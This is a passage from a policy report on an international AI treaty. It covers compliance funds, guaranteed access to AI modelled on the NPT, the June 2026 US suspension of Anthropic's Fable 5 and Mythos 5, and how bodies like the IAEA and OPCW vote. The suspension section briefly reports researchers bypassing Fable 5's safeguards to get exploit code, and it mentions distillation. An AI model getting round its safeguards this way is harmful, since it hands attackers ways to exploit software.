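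The UN has been working on a fund with the first two motives in mind. Its advisory body on AI proposed a global fund in 2024, and a 2025 report by Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he asked for $3 billion to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. That is about three times the largest budget of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, but contributions would be voluntary, with no scale setting what each government owes. Even the Multilateral Fund, which has such a scale, could raise only $360 million in new money this year.

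China has made a smaller, more definite offer. In July 2026, the day after the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding ceremony, Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to the Greek technology outlet Infocom. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), published by CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, presents the places as part of a push for more equitable AI development. Shared equally among the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing states, the places would come to about 37 per country.

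That would be enough to staff a small national register, but China has not tied the places to any limit on AI training. A government that can get free courses from Shanghai without admitting inspectors may see little reason to accept inspections for a similar benefit, so a treaty fund would have to offer more than courses.

### Whether the money is a bribe

A government that has just learned it cannot buy chips may see an offer of money as an attempt to buy its consent. The extra $80 million for China and India gives this suspicion some support, since the donors promised more if large countries joined. But unlike a bribe, which leaves the recipient better off, an incremental-cost grant covers an expense after somebody has checked it and leaves the recipient about where it would have been without the treaty.

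The formula makes the fund look honest by limiting the grant to the cost of complying, but such a grant gives a state no positive reason to comply. That reason has to come from the safety the treaty provides, the goods members can buy, or fear of the trade restrictions.

Another answer is that the rich members owe the money. In London, several donors cited the principle that the polluter pays, since their own industries had done most of the damage to the ozone layer. A similar argument can be made for AI, because a handful of American and Chinese companies built the systems that now worry everyone else. Washington would resist this argument. Even in 1990, one major donor's delegate insisted that the Fund should set no precedent for other negotiations, and members wrote a version of this condition into the treaty.

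The fund could at least avoid making the problem worse by publishing its formula, applying it to every applicant, and setting aside no extra money for any named country. It would give up the kind of offer donors used to attract China and India in 1990, but that offer came to four cents a person and was probably not why they joined.

### Whether the money helps a rival

American legislators would probably ask whether they were paying for China's AI industry. China counted as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol and became the largest recipient of its Multilateral Fund, which helped pay to convert refrigerator factories. Congress would almost certainly reject a similar arrangement for data centres.

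China does not need money from the fund, so it could contribute instead. The current UN scale assigns China about 20 per cent of the regular budget and the United States 22 per cent, so a fund using that scale would draw nearly equal sums from both. Beijing guards its status as a developing country, but it said in September 2025 that it would not seek new special treatment in WTO negotiations, which suggests some flexibility. As a donor, China would help decide which states received grants. That would do more to answer the charge of containment than any payment to Chinese companies, though only for the part of the treaty that spends money.

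Grants to other states carry their own risk, because a government that receives $12.5 million for monitoring can move the same amount from its own budget into chips. The fund should prefer to supply sensors and seals in kind, since they cannot train a model, and inspectors should own them. Paying for scattered chips to be moved into one modern data centre is harder to justify, because the chips would run better there. The Montreal rule on deducting savings would offset part of this advantage, and the fund could refuse to pay for any increase in power supply or networking.

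Payments can also encourage the activity they are meant to end. Under a separate UN scheme for trading carbon credits, chemical plants in China and India earned so much by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, that some appear to have made extra refrigerant. The Multilateral Fund limits this risk by refusing to pay for converting production capacity installed after July 1995. Its committee also had to agree on how to cap the HFC use that qualifies for money, according to the Fund's *96th meeting of the Executive Committee concludes successfully* (2025). An AI fund could exclude chips that a state bought after negotiations opened, so that nobody gained by building a cluster to collect a grant for monitoring it.

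No rule can stop a state from taking the money, training its staff and leaving the treaty a few years later. The grant would then have paid for a better-run cluster for a government that no longer accepted limits. But the other members would have learned from the registers and inspections how many chips it had and where they were.

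## Guaranteed access to AI benefits for members

An access guarantee is a treaty promise that suppliers will provide specified AI goods or services to every member in good standing. It could give a state something in place of the large models it has agreed not to train, which a grant for seals and inspectors does not. Offering one is also a more direct response to the charge of containment than offering money, because it commits suppliers to deliver the goods that containment would withhold. The best-known promise of this kind is in the NPT, whose members have argued for more than fifty years about what it obliges them to do.

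### The nuclear bargain

All but five members of the NPT have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided they keep their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). Members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those that can must help others, especially in developing areas.

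Article IV does not specify a supplier, quantity, price or date, so a member that cannot find anyone to sell it a reactor can complain at a conference but would struggle to show that any particular government had broken the treaty.

Under Article III, members may not provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing, using or producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. The article also requires inspectors to avoid hampering the buyer's economic or technological development.

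Article V of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closer to a real guarantee. At the time, some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Article V promised members without nuclear weapons a share in any benefits, through an international body, at a price that excluded research and development costs. The nuclear powers would keep the devices and carry out the explosions, much as an AI company lets customers use a model without handing it over. No country took up the offer, because fallout made the idea unattractive.

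Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council. The treaty does not require it to return what it received as a member.

### What suppliers and buyers made of it

Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, claims that Article IV gives it the right to enrich uranium. Most power reactors need uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons need about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both, and reaching reactor grade takes more than half the work of reaching weapons grade. American governments have usually replied that the article does not mention enrichment and protects only members that keep their other promises under the treaty. Iran concealed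 its plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and it refused to stop enriching when the Security Council ordered it to in 2006. A deal in 2015 capped the programme without settling the legal question. President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018, and Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025.

Iran also has a grievance about fuel supply. The Shah's government bought a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment consortium based in France, and lent it a billion dollars. The revolutionary government cancelled its fuel contract after 1979, then changed its mind, and France declined to deliver. Tehran has cited Eurodif ever since as proof that it must make its own fuel. The argument is convenient for a government that wants the option of building a bomb, but it would be much weaker if France had delivered the fuel.

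North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, partly because the Soviet Union offered it power reactors in return. It gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended it with a day to run. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium from a reactor it had built itself and operated as a member. It never received the Soviet reactors or the two that Washington promised in 1994. Because North Korea received so little civilian technology as a member, the case is poor evidence that sharing such technology helps cheats build weapons. But it does show that three months' notice gives the other members no real protection.

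Supplier states had meanwhile added conditions of their own. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes, with American heavy water. The following year, seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines urge restraint in selling enrichment plants and plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. Article III's condition covered only the supplied material, so a state could buy a reactor under inspection while running others uninspected. In 1992 the group went further, deciding to sell only to states that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards.

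That rule was sensible, and a conference of all the NPT's members endorsed it in 1995. Developing states still object that the group is a cartel that changes the treaty's bargain from outside it, much as they object to the Australia Group's controls on chemicals.

In September 2008, at Washington's urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its own rule to allow nuclear sales to India, which had never joined the NPT, had tested weapons and was keeping eight of its 22 reactors closed to inspectors. India promised to open the other 14 and to continue its moratorium on testing. It has since signed uranium deals with Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia, among others. Pakistan wanted the same treatment and did not get it, but China sold it more reactors, arguing that an older agreement covered them.

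India had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology, so the waiver could be defended as an exemption based on conduct. But the suppliers published no test that Pakistan could try to pass, and American officials openly valued India as a partner against China. States that had given up nuclear weapons decades earlier saw a non-party keep its weapons and receive the reward. An AI guarantee would similarly lose much of its appeal if a well-connected outsider could get the chips without the inspections.

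### A fuel reserve in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has tried to make the supply promise more dependable. Since 2019 it has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. That would fill the core of one large reactor and power a big city for about three years. Several governments, the European Union and an American non-profit backed by the investor Warren Buffett paid for the project, which cost about $150 million.

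The IAEA owns the uranium, and its Director General can release it to a state that meets three conditions:

- It has lost its fuel supply for a power plant and cannot buy replacement fuel on the market or from another government.
- The agency's latest safeguards report found no diversion of nuclear material in the state, and the agency's board has no open question about its compliance.
- It has a safeguards agreement that covers all its peaceful nuclear activities.

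The buying state pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to refill the bank. Neither the United States nor Russia can veto a sale because it dislikes the buyer. Developing countries worried that the bank would become an excuse to deny them enrichment, so the rules do not require a buyer to give up any rights.

No state has yet drawn on the bank, so nobody knows how it would perform in a crisis. It also covers only part of the supply chain, because a factory must still turn the uranium into fuel rods, and that factory may belong to the same supplier that cut the buyer off. Kazakhstan has no coast, so the agency needed transit agreements with Russia and China to move the uranium.

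A similar bank for AI would hold computing power. A stock of 5,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $156 million, roughly as much as the uranium reserve. But uranium keeps for decades, while replacing the chips every four years would alone cost about $39 million a year. The operator would also need models to run on the chips. It could use models with public weights or hold copies of private ones, though those would make the bank an attractive target for thieves.

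### What AI proposals offer members

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the nuclear powers would share civilian technology through an international agency. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe adapted the idea in 2024 as "Chips for Peace". Members of his coalition, led by the United States and its allies, would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing the benefits of safe AI with other states, and using chip controls to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

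O'Keefe's plan puts supply and denial in one agreement, so the states that control the chips also owe something to those that lack them. As in Belfield's plan, however, American allies would be the judges. They would decide which benefits were safe to share and when a recipient had earned them. Sharing is also the easiest commitment to postpone, as experience with Article IV has shown.

The MIRI draft gives members' requests to buy chips a presumption of approval, but a licence does not oblige anyone to sell. Dada writes in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that chips are so scarce that they go first to American buyers with confirmed orders. A Kenyan university could hold a licence for years without receiving a chip. Chipmaking equipment has no such presumption, so chip factories would be in the same position as enrichment plants under the NPT. Both give a state independence,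 which makes them the most valuable thing to receive and the most worrying to supply.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version of the draft, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. Its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and a few provisions partly put this into practice. The treaty's council could, by a two-thirds vote, authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. If the agency did not answer a request for a supervised run within 30 days, the request would be approved automatically, but the agency could extend the deadline as many times as it liked.

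Other provisions do the opposite. If inspectors could not tell whether a cluster was doing forbidden work, its owner would have to switch it off, even if the inspection methods were entirely at fault. The NPT, by contrast, requires inspectors to avoid hampering development. The draft also forbids members to assist banned research by teaching or publishing it, whereas the NPT's Article IV calls for the fullest exchange of scientific information. This difference is probably unavoidable, since a published training method can spread faster than any reactor part, and it means that an AI treaty cannot simply copy the nuclear wording.

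The exit clause is also stricter. Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It* borrows the NPT's phrase about extraordinary events, but the departing state must give up its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment during the year's notice and help the agency certify that it can no longer build dangerous systems. This would close the gap that North Korea used when it left the NPT. However, a state that had spent $156 million on chips could lose all of it by exercising its legal right to leave. The treaty could soften this with a guaranteed buyback at the chips' remaining value, which would be $78 million after two years if they lasted four.

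### Models, rented chips, delivered chips and weights

A treaty could guarantee AI in several forms, and the most useful ones to the receiver are mostly the hardest to take back.

| What a member gets | Value to the receiver | Usefulness for forbidden training | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use of a model over the internet | High for everyday work, with no data centre needed | Low, except for copying a model through its answers | Yes, within hours |
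| Rented computing in a foreign data centre | High for states with their own engineers | High unless the host monitors the work | Yes, within hours |
| Chips delivered to the member | Very high, since data and control stay at home | High unless inspectors or the hardware prevent it | Only future sales, unless the chips need renewable licences |
| Model weights | Very high if the member also has chips | Moderate, as a starting point for further training | No |

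Hosted use would suit most small states. A health ministry could start using a leading model immediately without building anything, although the company and its government might see the ministry's questions. The main danger is distillation, in which someone sends a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. A provider can look for suspicious patterns, but someone copying a model can spread the questions over many accounts.

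Rented computing needs closer supervision. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 1,000 rented chips would reach the draft's training limit in about 12 days, which would cost roughly $560,000 at $2 per chip per hour. The host can see the chips' power use and network traffic, so it has a good chance of noticing a training run that large if it monitors them, and it can end the contract.

Once chips are delivered, a state can keep running them during a dispute with the supplier, which is why suppliers worry. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe hardware that could cap computation, run only approved models or shut down when a cluster exceeded a limit. They also propose offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new permission code. They concede that many of these mechanisms are not ready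 for use.

Model weights would be the hardest benefit to take back. The MIRI draft allows some further training of existing models, but 1,000 H100s could use up that allowance in little more than a day. A state with the weights could then exceed the limit without repeating the expensive early training. For models whose weights are already public, a guarantee of access would add nothing except perhaps a promise not to punish anyone for using them.

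A sensible promise would probably cover hosted use for everyone, monitored rental of computing power, and chip deliveries to members that accept inspectors, but not unpublished model weights. A weakness of this combination is that it depends heavily on suppliers that can cut off service within hours, as American allies discovered in June 2026.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defence against cyberattacks. On 12 June the company received an order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order required the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign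 employees. The order gave no details of the security concern.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes part of the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any transfer to any foreign person anywhere, "until further notice". Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was querying Fable 5 once a minute, recorded the last answer at 9:58 p.m., less than five hours after the process began.

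According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld almost nothing from a determined attacker.

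On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic says the first organisations to regain access were American, and that it was still working with the government to extend access to foreign partners. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique and promised the government earlier access to future models. Baran (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

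The order followed a thin procedure and had a doubtful legal basis. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere. The essay also questions whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user never sees its weights or code. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but asked for a transparent process based on technical facts.

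Lutnick said the work on Fable 5 would "strengthen America's lead" (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). A foreign customer could fairly conclude that access depended on American advantage as well as on safety. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

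The order changed little for China, because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese customers, but it hit countries that had trusted American supply. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been trying out the model. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be disconnected overnight. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

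The order shows how quickly a supplier's government can act against friendly states on evidence it has not published. These users kept access to Anthropic's older models throughout. No treaty had promised them anything, so the episode does not prove that a treaty guarantee would fail. But any Chinese official considering a treaty based on hosted American models would ask how it would protect China, given that Britain had no protection from the order.

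### The same switch serves both sides

A guarantee of access reassures treaty members only if suppliers cannot cut them off at will, but cutting off a member that cheats is the treaty's main peaceful sanction. Reassurance and enforcement conflict most plainly over chips that need renewable licences, because a longer licence better protects members from a cutoff but also lets a cheating member keep using its chips for longer.

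Suppose a state has N chips and its supplier stops renewing their licences when L days remain. At the draft's rate of two years for 16 H100s, 10^24 FLOP takes roughly 11,700 chip-days. Before its chips stop, the state can therefore perform:

F = 10^24 × (N × L) / 11,700 FLOP

For the state with 5,000 chips, the results are:

| Days left on the licence | Computing possible before the chips stop | Comparison |
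|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Just under the draft's limit |
| 7 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Three-quarters of DeepSeek-R1 |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | About two-thirds of GPT-4 |
| 90 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Nearly twice GPT-4 |
| 365 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | About eight times GPT-4 |

A two-day licence would stop a cheat in time, but any dispute could shut down hospitals and tax offices within two days. A one-year licence would let them plan, but it would also give a government that decided to break the treaty time to complete a very large training run. The table shows the worst case, since inspectors might catch the run early and a state could rarely use all its chips for one job. Larger states would need even shorter licences, and for a state with a million chips, any licence longer than about 17 minutes would be too long to stop a cheat in time.

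The best solution is to make the chips worse at training models than at running them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a user's question takes only a few, so the alternative MIRI draft would let inspectors restrict the connections between chips. If the restriction held, the treaty could grant licences lasting years, because a cheating state would have to rebuild its network before it could train a large model. But researchers are looking for ways to train models over slow connections. The draft bans that research, partly because success would defeat the restriction.

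The treaty can also limit the grounds for cutting supply and impose penalties in stages. A state that refused an inspection might first lose new deliveries, then its largest clusters, and only much later the hosted services that its hospitals use. Most of the sanction's value comes from stopping the large clusters, because the treaty forbids large-scale training. Cutting off a clinic's AI medical assistant would add suffering and very little safety. Military planners would still find the staged approach frustratingly slow.

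### An Article IV for AI

With those limits, an access article might read roughly like this:

1. Every member in good standing may use AI for any peaceful purpose within the training limits, without discrimination.
2. A member whose companies offer a model to the public at home shall allow them to offer it to users in every other member in good standing, at the same time and on the same terms.
3. Members with large data centres shall reserve 2 per cent of their capacity for members that have lost their supply. The charge shall exclude the cost of developing any model.
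4. A government may suspend supply to a member only after the administering body finds a breach, or in an emergency caused by a defect in the model. An emergency suspension shall apply equally to the supplier's own citizens, leave an older model available, and lapse after 14 days unless the body confirms it.
5. A member that has lost its supply may draw on the reserve if its latest inspection found no breach.
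6. A member that withdraws shall surrender its covered chips and receive their remaining value.
7. This article creates no right to chipmaking equipment, unpublished weights or training above the limits.

The second clause is the most valuable for ordinary users. It would stop a government from keeping its companies' best public models for its own citizens, but it would not force a company to sell at a loss or enter every market. The reserve in the third clause protects against a supplier that still finds an excuse to withhold access. Its pricing rule comes from Article V of the NPT.

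The June order would have broken the fourth clause. It targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because the company could not tell users apart. The partial return of Mythos 5 then favoured American organisations, and the suspension lasted 18 days. Such a rule would still have allowed Washington to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone while experts examined Amazon's findings, which would have been the right response if the fault had been serious.

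The last clause would be the hardest for Beijing to accept. China has capable models of its own, and hosted access to Claude would not make up for lacking ASML's best lithography machines. The clause would treat chip factories as the United States has tried to treat Iranian enrichment. Leaving the question open, as the NPT did, would only postpone the argument until a crisis. A more promising compromise might let members buy equipment for factories that inspectors monitor from the start, with deliveries spread over several years. Other members would still have to worry that a buyer would leave the treaty and keep the factory, because inspectors cannot remove a chip plant from the country.

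### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

China has campaigned at the UN for a general version of the Article IV right. According to Zhang (2021), in *Arms-curbs proposal by China passed in UN*, a report in the state-run China Daily, China's 2021 draft resolution asserted that all countries may exchange equipment, materials, science and technology for peaceful purposes. This wording is very close to the NPT's. Huang, of the South China Morning Post, reports that the United States voted against the draft in committee and that China's representative complained of "abuse" of export controls.

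The full UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* in 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The 2022 resolution of the same name explicitly recalled the NPT. The 2024 version received 105 votes in favor and 53 against, with 24 abstentions. Support for China's resolution had grown by 27 votes in three years, while opposition had not grown.

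A separate committee vote in 2024 was closer, with 87 states in favour of keeping one disputed paragraph of the preamble, 53 against and 22 abstaining, according to the UN General Assembly's committee report. The sponsors included Russia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Venezuela. General Assembly resolutions do not oblige states to change their export rules, and some governments may have voted with a large trading partner. Even so, a treaty with a real supply promise would offer these states something that over a hundred governments have asked for.

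In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the argument in a statement that also covered military AI, and urged countries to lift "undue" export controls. The resolutions also give other states some leverage over China, which processes most of the world's rare earths. If every country has a right to exchange materials for peaceful purposes, China would find it awkward to exclude rare earths from an AI treaty's supply promise. Negotiators could ask it to guarantee members a supply of them in return for guaranteed access to chips.

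### What a guarantee does to denial

Unreliable supply makes denial harder to sustain. After the June order, The Decoder reported that several German researchers had called for Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute disagreed, arguing that Europe could not match models like Fable 5 and should secure access by contract, in exchange for data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. If governments build their own models, a treaty will have more suppliers to cover. A dependable guarantee of access would support Röttger's approach and so should improve coverage over time. It would have less effect on China, whose domestic industry already has momentum and strong political backing.

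How much outsiders lose depends on what they can still get without joining. If anyone with a credit card can use the best models, membership adds little except protection from a sudden cut-off. The MIRI draft leaves rented computing open to non-parties, and public weights are free to all. To make guaranteed access valuable, members could reserve the protected supply, the computing bank and large chip deliveries for themselves, while leaving ordinary hosted services open to outsiders. Barring outsiders from everything would increase their loss, but it would also cut off patients and schoolchildren in countries whose governments had refused to sign. India's nuclear waiver suggests that members would soon be tempted to make exceptions to such a ban.

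Guaranteed access makes denial more consistent because a government must state its reason for cutting supply. It also slows the response to a suspected violation, so the treaty would need to let inspectors halt a suspicious cluster at once while the state under inquiry kept its other services.

Forbidden training would be easier to detect if the guarantee moved work into monitored data centres. A ministry that uses a hosted model does not need its own cluster, so inspectors have one fewer site to visit. Delivering chips makes detection harder, because each new site needs cameras and staff. But hosting also lets the supplier's government observe foreign customers' activity. Members will not trust the arrangement unless the host can check for forbidden training without reading their data, and the tools for doing that reliably are still immature.

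None of this restrains a supplier that breaks its commitments. If the proposed article had been in force in June, Washington could have ignored it, and the reserve would have covered only part of the shortfall. Dada proposes that countries that hold other parts of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, bargain together. Europe hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, against more than 75 per cent in the United States, so it could not retaliate by withholding models. A treaty that allowed these countries to suspend their own exports to a supplier in breach would give Washington or Beijing a reason to comply. But neither founder is likely to include this provision in the first draft, because it would also give the Netherlands and South Korea a denial measure against the two most powerful members.

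## A neutral body to administer the restrictions

A treaty that forbids suppliers from cutting off a member until a breach has been found must specify who makes that finding. If the United States made it, China would call it containment however good the evidence, and the United States would be no more willing to accept a finding made by China. A neutral administering body is the obvious solution, but no existing body does the whole job. The closest ones do part of it and rely on powerful governments for the rest.

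### Four tasks

Running a denial measure involves setting the criteria, collecting evidence of what states are doing, deciding whether the evidence shows a breach, and ordering suppliers to stop. One body could do all four tasks or only one, and what makes it neutral differs from task to task.

Voting matters most when the body sets criteria, because a technical-looking threshold can favour whichever state is ahead when it takes effect. The group that votes also has to meet often. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposed treaty whose members would meet at least once a year to review the training compute threshold, but they also cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think it may need revising every couple of months. An assembly of a hundred governments cannot work at that pace, so a small committee or the staff would make most of the changes, and states would want to know who had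 appointed them.

Collecting evidence neutrally depends on who employs the inspectors and where their tips come from. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s borrowed its inspectors from member states, and in 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq. Its successor put inspectors on the UN payroll. A neutral inspectorate can also check what governments tell it. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic, though the United States still invaded two weeks later. An AI body would need engineers skilled enough to recognise a false accusation about a data centre, and enough access to check it.

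The location of the body matters because the host country issues visas to staff and delegates, and its intelligence services have the advantage of working at home. Hosting can also protect a body. In 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian officers trying to break into the wireless network of the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague from a car parked next door. Governments also value hosting. Global Times' *China’s Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* describes Xiamen, Brussels and Valparaíso in Chile competing to host the secretariat of a treaty on marine life.

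Dependence on a few large funders can undo this neutrality. When the United States decided to leave the World Health Organization, the organisation's members had to cut the planned 2026–27 budget by $1.1 billion and still faced a $1.5 billion shortfall, Health Policy Watch reported, while China promised $50 million a year. The WHO did nothing improper, but its largest donors' opinions plainly matter to its future. An AI body could limit this dependence by capping each state's share of the budget and keeping enough in reserve to operate for a year or two without its biggest payer. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States and China pay the whole regular budget, so either could stop most of the inspections by withholding its share.

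Deciding on a breach and ordering denial are mainly questions of voting. The nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties have each settled them differently.

### The IAEA's Board and the Security Council

The nuclear system separates the last two tasks. The IAEA's inspectors gather evidence, its Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, and the Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions. The Board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. Most Board decisions need only a majority of those voting for or against, so no state has a veto on the Board.

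If the Board finds non-compliance, the agency's statute requires it to report the state to the Security Council, but the Board has treated the timing as its own choice. It found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, three years after Natanz was exposed, and reported it the following February. The delay helped build some support for action. The Arms Control Association noted that governments usually sympathetic to Iran had either backed the 2005 resolution or abstained, which an American official called "significant". In December 2006 the Security Council, including China, imposed sanctions unanimously. China would be very unlikely to vote for a list drawn up by the US Commerce Department.

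The second round went worse. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. That vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

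By then the evidence was getting old. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that inspectors had not had access to key Iranian sites since the bombing. Iran's mission complained that the Board had acted "nonconsensually" (The Express Tribune, 2026), although the Board's rules have never required consensus. CTV News expected no specific punishment from the UN, because Russia and China can veto it.

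A majority vote let the Board reach a finding over the objections of two great powers, but the veto then stopped the finding from having much effect. Israel and the United States bombed Iran soon after the finding, without waiting for the Security Council. The 15 months between the finding and the referral would be a far more harmful delay for AI. In that time, 5,000 H100-equivalents running at the speed the MIRI draft assumes could perform nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about ten times the computation that trained GPT-4.

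### Inspection by default at the chemical weapons body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention from The Hague. Its Executive Council has 41 members, elected by region, with some seats in each region going to states with large chemical industries. Substantive decisions ordinarily need the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes.

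Challenge inspections, by contrast, go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, or 31 members, vote to stop them within 12 hours. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the vote, and the Council may stop a request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. An accused state would therefore need broad support on the Council to keep inspectors out.

No member is known to have used the procedure since the convention came into force in 1997. Governments probably fear a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing, and they can ask the Council to obtain an explanation first. The procedure may still deter cheating.

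Syria tested whether the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could identify and penalise violators. For several years its investigators could establish that someone had used chemical weapons there but had no authority to name the culprit. A joint team with the UN did that until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify culprits, and in 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia could not veto the suspension, though it was a mild penalty and came four years after the attacks.

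The organisation's history also shows how a powerful member can put pressure on its staff. Its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, was re-elected unopposed in 2000. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and campaigned to remove him. A special conference dismissed him that April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani says Washington wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there and weakened the argument for war. American officials denied it. In 2003 an international tribunal that hears staff disputes ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

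The motion to remove Bustani passed even though fewer than half of the delegations that took part voted for it, because the rule counted only votes for and against. An AI treaty could require two-thirds of all members, present or not, to dismiss the chief inspector during a fixed term. That would stop a government from winning by persuading others to abstain, though it would not prevent financial pressure.

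### The two groups on the ozone committee

The Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund has seven donors and seven recipients, and its chair alternates between the two groups each year. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting and a majority within each group. If all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group.

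The Montreal Protocol's original voting rule favoured the big users. To tighten limits without consensus, members needed a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of all members' total consumption of the chemicals. In 1990 they replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities among both developed and developing countries, as part of the London bargain that created the Multilateral Fund. A vote weighted by AI computing power would have the same defect, since the United States hosts more than 75 per cent of that power.

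In practice the committee has settled matters by consensus, and the double majority mainly assures both sides that they cannot be outvoted. Consensus is easier because members are usually arguing about money, which they can split. A committee deciding whether China had hidden a training run would have no such compromise available. The committee also has no general power to punish. It can withhold an instalment of funding, but the full meeting of the parties decides whether a country has broken the treaty.

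| Task | IAEA | OPCW | Ozone treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Safeguards agreements with each state | The convention and its lists of chemicals | Meeting of the parties; the Fund's committee sets rules for grants |
| Collecting evidence | Agency inspectors, helped by national intelligence | Inspectors, including challenge inspections | Governments' own figures and independent verifiers |
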